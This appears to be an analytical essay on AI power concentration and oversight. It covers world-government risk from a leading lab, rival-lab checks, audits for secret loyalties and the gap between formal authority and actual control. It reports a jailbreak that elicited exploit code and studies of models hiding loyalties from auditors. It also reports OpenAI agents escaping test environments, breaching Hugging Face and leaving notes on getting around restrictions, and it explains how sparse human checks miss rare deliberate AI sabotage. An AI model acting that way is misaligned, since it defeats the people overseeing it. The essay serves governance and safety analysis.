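The numbers come from gut estimates and a simple model built on more gut estimates, so the ranking is more useful than the 23% figure. One of the two largest risks is that a democratic leader teams up with a leading AI company. Separating the state from the labs gives little protection if the president and a chief executive want the same thing. The other risk is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, which is the best argument against safeguards that would greatly slow the democracies.

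### The first project as a world government

If a project builds AGI and can control it, somebody has to decide which values the AI should have and whom it should obey when its instructions are unclear. The obvious choice is the project's own board, which would then also control the systems that the AGI builds. After a large intelligence explosion, those systems might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* that the board could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned one. The board itself would then decide whether to give the power back.

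This is most likely if AI progress is fast, sustained and concentrated. A simple model shows why speed matters. If the ability of AI doubled every year, a leader three months ahead would always be about 1.19 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose that growth accelerates, so that ability at time *t* is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date at which the formula would reach infinity. With time measured in months, the leader's ability divided by the follower's is

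(*T* − *t* + 3)/(*T* − *t*) = 1 + 3/(*T* − *t*).

A three-month lead becomes far more valuable as *T* approaches. Thirty months before *T*, the leader is only 1.1 times as capable as a rival three months behind. Three months before *T*, it is twice as capable, and about a week before, 13 times.

Real growth would never reach *T*, because the project would run short of chips, electricity or ideas. Once progress slowed, the follower would start to catch up. Progress therefore has to continue long enough for the leader to make its advantage permanent, and it has to happen mostly inside the project. If the project still needed a Dutch company's machines or a Taiwanese company's chips, those suppliers could demand a share of control.

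MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over first. No one at home could do that to a government project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless they received the model weights. A coalition of countries would be harder to pressure because it could include the countries that make the equipment and would have fewer strong opponents. An international project is therefore the most likely to end up ruling the world, though probably the least likely to end up under a single dictator. Anyone who thinks no institution should have so much power could fairly count the greater chance of world rule against an international project.

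One proposal for an international project would give countries fixed shares of the vote, because the project might end up ruling the world. If every citizen had one vote, a country that could quickly create digital citizens, or raise children with artificial wombs and robots, could outvote the rest.

They would also accept a coalition of democracies instead of a world democracy. They argue that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including everyone adds only about one more. The nine countries in MacAskill's plan have roughly 760 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, so the arithmetic is right. But the board would consist of nine governments' representatives, so those people would be represented only if elections still worked, and the governments might depend on their citizens much less after an intelligence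 explosion.

### Can competing projects check one another?

Rival labs have the expertise to notice when a competitor's model favours its maker, and a commercial reason to publicise it. They also have to sell good models to keep their customers, which gives the rest of society access to strong AI. Hadshar and Davidson concede that rules could make a single project do some of this, but its leaders could later change the rules. A company that stopped selling competitive products would lose money even if no one enforced a rule.

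This protection depends on the labs remaining similarly capable. Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but that during an intelligence explosion a lead of a few months might leave every other lab helpless. Competitors are also a weak check on the government if it can pressure all of them. In June 2026, two of the three leading American labs gave way to government pressure within a few weeks. A president who could make all three give way, in secret and for worse reasons, would have much of the power of a national project with less public scrutiny.

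Having more holders of powerful AI also creates risks. A close race leaves each lab less time for safety work, as Cotra acknowledges, and every extra holder is another target for thieves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, partly because wide diffusion makes dangerous abilities harder to monitor.

How much rival labs protect against a seizure of power depends on the AI ability involved. If one lab's AI finds a flaw in military software, another lab's AI can find it too and help repair it. A second lab helps much less against a new pathogen, because designing a pathogen may take far less time than vaccinating a population. Having three or four strong labs rather than one probably provides most of the protection against a coup. Giving the same models to millions of people would add less protection and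 much more danger of misuse.

To keep the labs close in capability, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. Competitors would be at most about a year behind if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and about a month behind if it grew tenfold in a month. The maximum lead would therefore shrink during an intelligence explosion, when the rule mattered most, but only if inspectors could measure the leader's compute and the sale went through in days.

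### Sharing access within government

In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar supports giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. Congress could use them to examine what the executive's AI is doing, and courts could use them to review evidence that no human staff could read in time.

Coup researchers have found that many rulers divide their armed forces so that no single commander can seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies this idea to computing and argues that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Suppose Congress, the Supreme Court and the state governments could each use AI to expose an illegal order. A plotter would need only one company's help to stop them if they all rented the same model from the same cloud company, but would have to stop each one separately if they used different models on different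 companies' machines.

The number of copies matters as well. If the White House can run a million copies of a model and Congress can afford only a thousand, Congress can do far less with it, even if both have the same formal right to use it. Congress would need its own chips, and probably its own technical staff.

Cotra would go further and require companies to sell any model they use internally to any buyer. This would prevent a lab from secretly keeping its best AI for itself. But it would have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos to everybody as soon as its own staff used it, before the owners of important software had time to fix it. A safer version would give each new model immediately to the branches of government and a few competing labs, with public sale later.

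### Published rules for model behaviour

A lab can publish the rules it trains its models to follow. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that Anthropic wants its model to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution's statement that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

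If the training works, an executive who wanted help with a coup would first have to retrain the model, which takes time and usually other people. Publishing the model's rules also lets outsiders complain when it breaks them. However, as an article in Lawfare objects, a political constitution limits a ruler's power to protect the ruled, and Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do that. The company can rewrite it, or train a private model without it.

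Cotra wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, set up internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this, and have an outside party check. That would be a clear improvement in a private lab, but it would do less against a head of state, who can influence what the law is. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, and an AI trained only to follow formal law might have obeyed the new laws. An AI that judged for itself whether a government was legitimate would be safer in such a case, but it would also have considerable political power.

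Researchers can partly test these rules. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 requests for help with authoritarian projects, including censorship, rigged elections and military coups. But a competent plotter would divide the work into thousands of ordinary-looking tasks, which are harder to refuse than an obvious request.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users noticed it searching for Elon Musk's opinions. xAI said the model had inferred that it should match its maker's views, and changed its instructions. This behavior was easy to detect because users could see the searches, but a deliberate loyalty would probably be much better hidden.

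The experimental evidence on finding secret loyalties in AI models is mixed. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question a model mostly missed a hidden loyalty to one politician, while checks of the training data did better. *AuditBench* (2026) reports more success with questioning. It covers 56 models with hidden behaviours, some of them secret loyalties in geopolitics. An automated investigator did best when other models helped it produce varied questions, but its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models to conceal the behaviour. Real plotters would presumably choose a training method that concealed the loyalty well from known audits.

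Auditors should therefore examine the training data and the weights as well as talk to the finished model. Secure records of who changed the data would also help, because a chief executive could give auditors a clean copy and add the loyalty afterwards.

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to have its own evaluator, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office. The head of that office serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, which is better protection than most regulators have. Congress would still need to pass a law giving the evaluator access, and a president could veto it. Private researchers can start evaluating commercial models without such a law. Labs have some reason to cooperate, because if an official asked them to build a hidden loyalty into a model, they could reply that regular outside audits would probably find it.

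### A single project that only does pre-training

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest limiting a central project to pre-training models and testing them for safety. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The project would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them to particular uses and compete to sell them. Only one organisation would be making the underlying models stronger, so Western labs wouldn't race each other at that stage, but the public would still have a choice of suppliers.

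The proposal would remove much of a monopoly's commercial power. The project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or use the profits for lobbying. The proposal would also improve the chance of finding a hidden loyalty in the model, because several companies would be studying it and would lose customers if it proved disloyal. But if they missed the loyalty, it could end up in every company's products.

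Exclusive access is the harder problem. The project would want to use its own AI systems as researchers to design the next model, so it would still have the systems that matter most in an intelligence explosion. The companies would get slightly weaker models, and by then a six-month-old model might be almost useless as a check on the project. The companies should receive each model on the day the project begins to use it internally. Congress would also have to define in law which companies qualify and let rejected companies sue, because otherwise the president could choose companies unlikely to cause trouble.

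## Who really decides: formal authority and actual control

Formal authority, the official right to decide, and actual control, the ability to decide in practice, often belong to different people. In Intelsat, for example, many governments had votes, but Comsat ran the system from day to day. Similarly, Congress could give several companies a legal right to a national project's newest model, but only the project's engineers would know which model was the newest, so Congress might not know whether the companies had received it.

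The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in 1997 how this can happen even when everybody follows the rules. In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate can only recommend one. Some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. If the boss learns enough to tell them apart, which happens with probability *E*, the boss chooses. If only the subordinate does, the boss does best to accept the recommendation, provided that their interests overlap enough. If the subordinate learns enough with probability *e*, the share of decisions that the subordinate makes in effect is

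(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If a safety board has time to understand only one training run in five, and the engineers it works with understand them all, the engineers in effect make 80% of the decisions, even though the board approves every one. This does no harm if the engineers want what the board wants, but the board will have trouble finding out if they don't.

### Where actual control comes from

Information is only one source of control. Someone with the right passwords can copy a model or shut it down, regardless of how the board voted. Staff can resign, investors can withhold money and cloud companies can refuse to supply computing, but these threats work only if the project can't easily replace what it would lose. Acting quickly or in secret also gives a person control, because others may object too late or not at all.

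Each source suggests a question to ask of any arrangement:

| Source of control | Question | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Who hears first about a new ability or a failed test, and whom must they tell? | The board hears only from the chief executive |
| Technical access | Who can start, copy, change or shut down the model? | The overseers have to ask the lab to press the button |
| Power to withhold | Whose staff, money or chips could the project not replace within a month? | One supplier provides all the computing |
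| Speed | How long does a decision take to carry out, and how long does an objection take? | A release takes an hour and an appeal takes six months |
| Secrecy | Who has a right to object but wouldn't know that there was anything to object to? | Legislators vote on a budget with no description |

Fear of later punishment can also make labs obey officials who lack formal authority over them, which is partly why Chinese officials can direct labs in which the state has almost no ownership stake.

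### Who decided to use the atomic bomb?

President Roosevelt was formally in charge of the Manhattan Project, but hardly anyone else with a right to question it knew it existed. In October 1941 he restricted discussion of atomic policy to himself and five others: Vice President Henry Wallace, War Secretary Henry Stimson, the army's chief of staff George Marshall, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The State Department heard about the bomb only shortly before the Yalta conference of February 1945. The Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver without learning that it would be used in the magnets at Oak Ridge.

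Most members of Congress voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing it. When the sums became too large to hide in the army's budget, Stimson, Marshall and Bush told three House leaders about the project in February 1944 and four senators that June. These seven helped get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee investigating waste in war spending had begun asking about Hanford. Stimson told Truman that the site was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. When Truman asked again the following year, Stimson refused to tell him more.

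Truman became vice president in January 1945, and still nobody told him about the Manhattan Project. Wallace had known about it in the same job, so access to the secret depended on Roosevelt's trust rather than the office. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April, 13 days after Roosevelt's death made him president. Soviet spies had been reporting from inside Los Alamos for months by then, so the secrecy had kept much more from Congress than from Stalin.

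Preparations were far advanced by that time. On 1 June a committee under Stimson advised using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. On 4 July Britain gave the consent that the Quebec Agreement required, with little debate. Later that month about 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had rejected detailed public terms of surrender. Groves held the petition back, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

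Groves also drafted the order to attack. General Thomas Handy signed it on 25 July, with approval from Stimson and Marshall, who were with Truman at Potsdam. It instructed the air force to drop the first bomb on one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more as soon as they were ready. Historians have found no written order from Truman. He knew the plan and agreed with it, but Groves later described Truman's part as a decision not to interfere. Officers in the Pacific made the second attack two days earlier than planned because of the weather forecast, bombing Nagasaki on 9 August without a new decision from Washington.

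On 10 August Truman told the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission, and it obeyed. He had held that authority since April, but until he gave this order, the bombing would continue unless he stopped it.

The founders of a national AI project would face the same choice about what happens when nobody intervenes. If each new model starts work on its successor as soon as it passes its tests, a president who does nothing has in effect approved an intelligence explosion. The project could instead require the president's written permission each time, which would also make it harder to claim later that nobody had decided.

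### Boards that can dismiss a chief executive

OpenAI's directors had unusually strong formal authority in November 2023. They sat on the board of a nonprofit that controlled the business, investors had no votes on that board, and the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been consistently candid with them.

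The directors controlled very little else. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and it now offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been about to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they would have kept the model weights but lost almost everyone who knew how to improve them. Late on 21 November they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

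The directors had also been short of information. Helen Toner, one of the three, later recalled that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from Twitter. They shared very little themselves. They may have had legal reasons for not explaining what Altman had done, but their silence left the staff to choose between a popular chief executive and an unexplained decision.

OpenAI tried to settle who was in charge by restructuring. In December 2024 the company announced a plan under which the nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, it decided to leave the nonprofit in control. In the final version, completed that October, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.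 Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own rules would allow it.

This is a real power, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors at the time also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The committee's chair was not on the company's board and could attend its meetings only as an observer. A director who wanted to dismiss Altman today would face much the same problem as in 2023, because the staff could still leave and OpenAI would still need other companies' money and computing power.

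Anthropic gives a similar power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and elect most of its board. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. It called this a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. If the provision survived the company's stock-market listing, shareholders could not use it without the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes. As far as is publicly known, the trustees have never tried to overrule the management, so it's hard to say whether they could succeed where OpenAI's directors failed. They would have a better chance if staff already knew what the trustees would regard as a reason to act.

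Voting power mattered little in the most serious interruption to Anthropic's business so far. The interruption reportedly began with a warning from Amazon, a large investor whose shares normally carry no votes.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards against hacking. Both were offline by the night of 12 June.

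Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what came next, based partly on two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too.

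Other reports differ on some details. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) puts Jassy's conversation on Friday. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

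The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of an unspecified threat to national security.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Documented by the company |
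| 11 June | Jassy tells officials about the jailbreak | Reported from unnamed sources |
| 12 June, afternoon | Officials set a 90-minute deadline | Reported from unnamed sources |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export order | Documented by the company; Bloomberg published the letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose both models | Withdrawal documented; the hour is reported |
| 26 June | Approved organisations may use Mythos 5 again | Documented in a second letter, which Anthropic confirmed |
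| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Documented by the company |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | Documented by the company |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason (News Times, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

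Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick relied on a regulation about exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

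Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either one fits. The regulation covers a list of countries, whereas the letter also covered citizens of American allies. It is also unclear whether Anthropic exported anything. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights or the code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

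The department could argue that access to Fable is almost as good as having the technology, because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. The essay replies that programmers can also partly reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rules exclude finished programs. This reply seems strong, but no judge had accepted it when Anthropic had to decide whether to obey.

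Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role. He also testified that other departments had not reviewed the order, because the rules didn't require it. He pointed to CAISI for the technical assessment. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards might still leave a risk that officials wouldn't accept, but the government has not published an assessment that would settle the question.

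Anthropic maintained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access.

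The jailbreak may not have been the main reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. If this report is right, Amazon's warning gave officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted to do. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military use is another possible motive, and it can't be ruled out because the process was secret.

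Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It had also promised the government that it would expand early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for the government's tests. Under the executive order of 2 June, early access was voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies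 now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow that order.

The government could act quickly and in secret, but only Anthropic and its cloud partners could switch the models off, so it needed the company to comply. The government secured that compliance within hours, on what Charlie Bullock of LawAI called "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic could have left the models online and gone to court, but it would have risked criminal penalties while preparing to list its shares. If it had published the weights on 9 June, an order to Anthropic could not have taken the model away from anyone who had already downloaded it.

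### What OpenAI's overseers might not have learned

Three weeks after Fable returned, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries this account by the New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages.

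The emails are known only from that reporting, but OpenAI has admitted part of the problem. Its technical report acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One reported sign, according to The Decoder, was that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around the company's internal restrictions.

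If a government inspector had asked OpenAI for a full report in early July, the company might have left out the emails, which embarrassed its executives. It couldn't have reported the attack, because it didn't know about it until well into the month. OpenAI's staff searched their logs and found that their own models were responsible only after Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July. A duty to report incidents would not have helped until somebody noticed the attack. The inspector would have needed direct access to the logs, software to search them, and a private way for employees to get in touch. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but they have to know that they can report and be willing to risk their careers.

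OpenAI also decides how to apply its own safety rules, which call for stronger safeguards when a model's hacking ability reaches a "critical" level of risk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models had reached that level on a plain reading of the rules, since they had worked independently for a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune (2026) asked whether they had. A written threshold restricts a company much less if the company also decides when its models have crossed it.

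Being informed may not be enough either. Staff had complained about security to OpenAI's leaders and board for years, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. They argued that foreign governments could get sensitive technical information fairly easily, so a spy might have known more about OpenAI's research than the American officials responsible for overseeing it. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems. In August a senior executive reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, seemingly because of the public embarrassment in July rather than the earlier private warnings.

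OpenAI later split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biology and hacking into the teams that build the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* makes a fair case for the change, since warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them. But the people who assess a model's risks may now report to those who have to ship it. An outside overseer should ask whether any of the assessors can still delay a release.

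### When AI does the research

The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of control, since no person at OpenAI chose to carry it out. But AI systems are also making more decisions with permission. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

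Leading a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily mean making a quarter of the decisions. People at Anthropic still set the goals, divide up the chips and approve releases. But research also involves many smaller choices, such as which experiment to run next or which odd result to ignore, and supervisors may approve these without understanding them.

Suppose ten researchers spend an eight-hour day checking an AI's decisions, and each check takes half an hour. Together they can check 160 decisions a day. If the AI makes 200 a day, they check 80% of them. If it makes 10,000 under the same company charter, they check 1.6%, and by Aghion and Tirole's measure the AI in effect makes the other 98.4%.

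How much this matters depends on what goes wrong. If 1% of the 10,000 decisions are bad and the researchers choose 160 at random, the chance that they find at least one bad decision is

1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 80%.

They would soon know something was wrong, despite checking very little. But if only one decision in 10,000 is bad, such as a hidden instruction in the next model's training data, they would have a 1.6% chance of checking it that day. Random checks are therefore good at catching widespread carelessness but likely to miss a rare, deliberate act. Automated monitors can read everything, but then people have to trust the monitors.

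A lab could reserve its biggest decisions for people. It might start only 20 large training runs a year, few enough for a board to study each one properly. But the lab's own AI would probably write the briefings. Truman relied on Stimson and Groves for what he knew about the bomb. A board that relied on a model to describe that model's proposed successor would be in a weaker position than Truman, because its members might not understand the subject well enough to ask good questions. A second briefing by a competitor's model would help, if the lab were willing to show a competitor its plans.

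People could gradually lose the ability to choose differently, without anyone voting for it, even while they keep the formal right to make every decision. Each time a lab lets its AI skip a human check, the work goes a little faster, and a lab that refuses to skip checks may fall behind.

### Do formal rules matter anyway?

Charters still matter. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that citizens can restrain a ruler only if they agree on what counts as an abuse, because people who resist alone are easy to punish. A constitution helps by publicly defining abuses in advance. A lab's charter might do the same for its staff, investors and the courts.

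OpenAI's crisis is the obvious counterexample, since the staff rallied round the chief executive and against the board that the charter had put in charge. But the directors never pointed to a rule that Altman had broken, so the charter gave the staff nothing definite to defend. If he had released a model after the board had forbidden it in writing, more of them might have taken the board's side. The directors' legal position also had some value even in defeat. Altman needed their agreement to return, he did not immediately get back his own seat on the board, and he had to accept an outside investigation. (It later found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.)

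OpenAI's restructuring is better evidence that formal rules matter. Management and investors had strong reasons to remove the nonprofit's control, and the staff owned shares that would probably have gained value as a result. Two state officials objected under old laws about charities. They had no chips or researchers to withhold, but OpenAI could not easily complete the change over their objections, so it gave way.

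The June withdrawal is less encouraging. People did try to uphold the law. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and members of Congress had already asked the Commerce Department to explain its authority, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). But the episode lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic gave in on the first day. In the dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude, a court ruled for Anthropic six months after the government had acted. That is fast for a court, but an intelligence explosion could take less time.

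Rules are therefore likely to work best if they take effect without anyone having to win a confrontation first. Under Truman's instruction of 10 August 1945, the army needed his permission to use the next atomic bomb, and he could prevent its use by withholding that permission. A lab could similarly make the passwords that let a new model work on AI research expire every 30 days unless the safety committee renewed them. A committee with doubts could let them expire without having to confront a chief executive whom the staff adored. The engineers could still issue new passwords without permission, but they would be breaking a rule that all their colleagues understood, and some colleagues would probably object.
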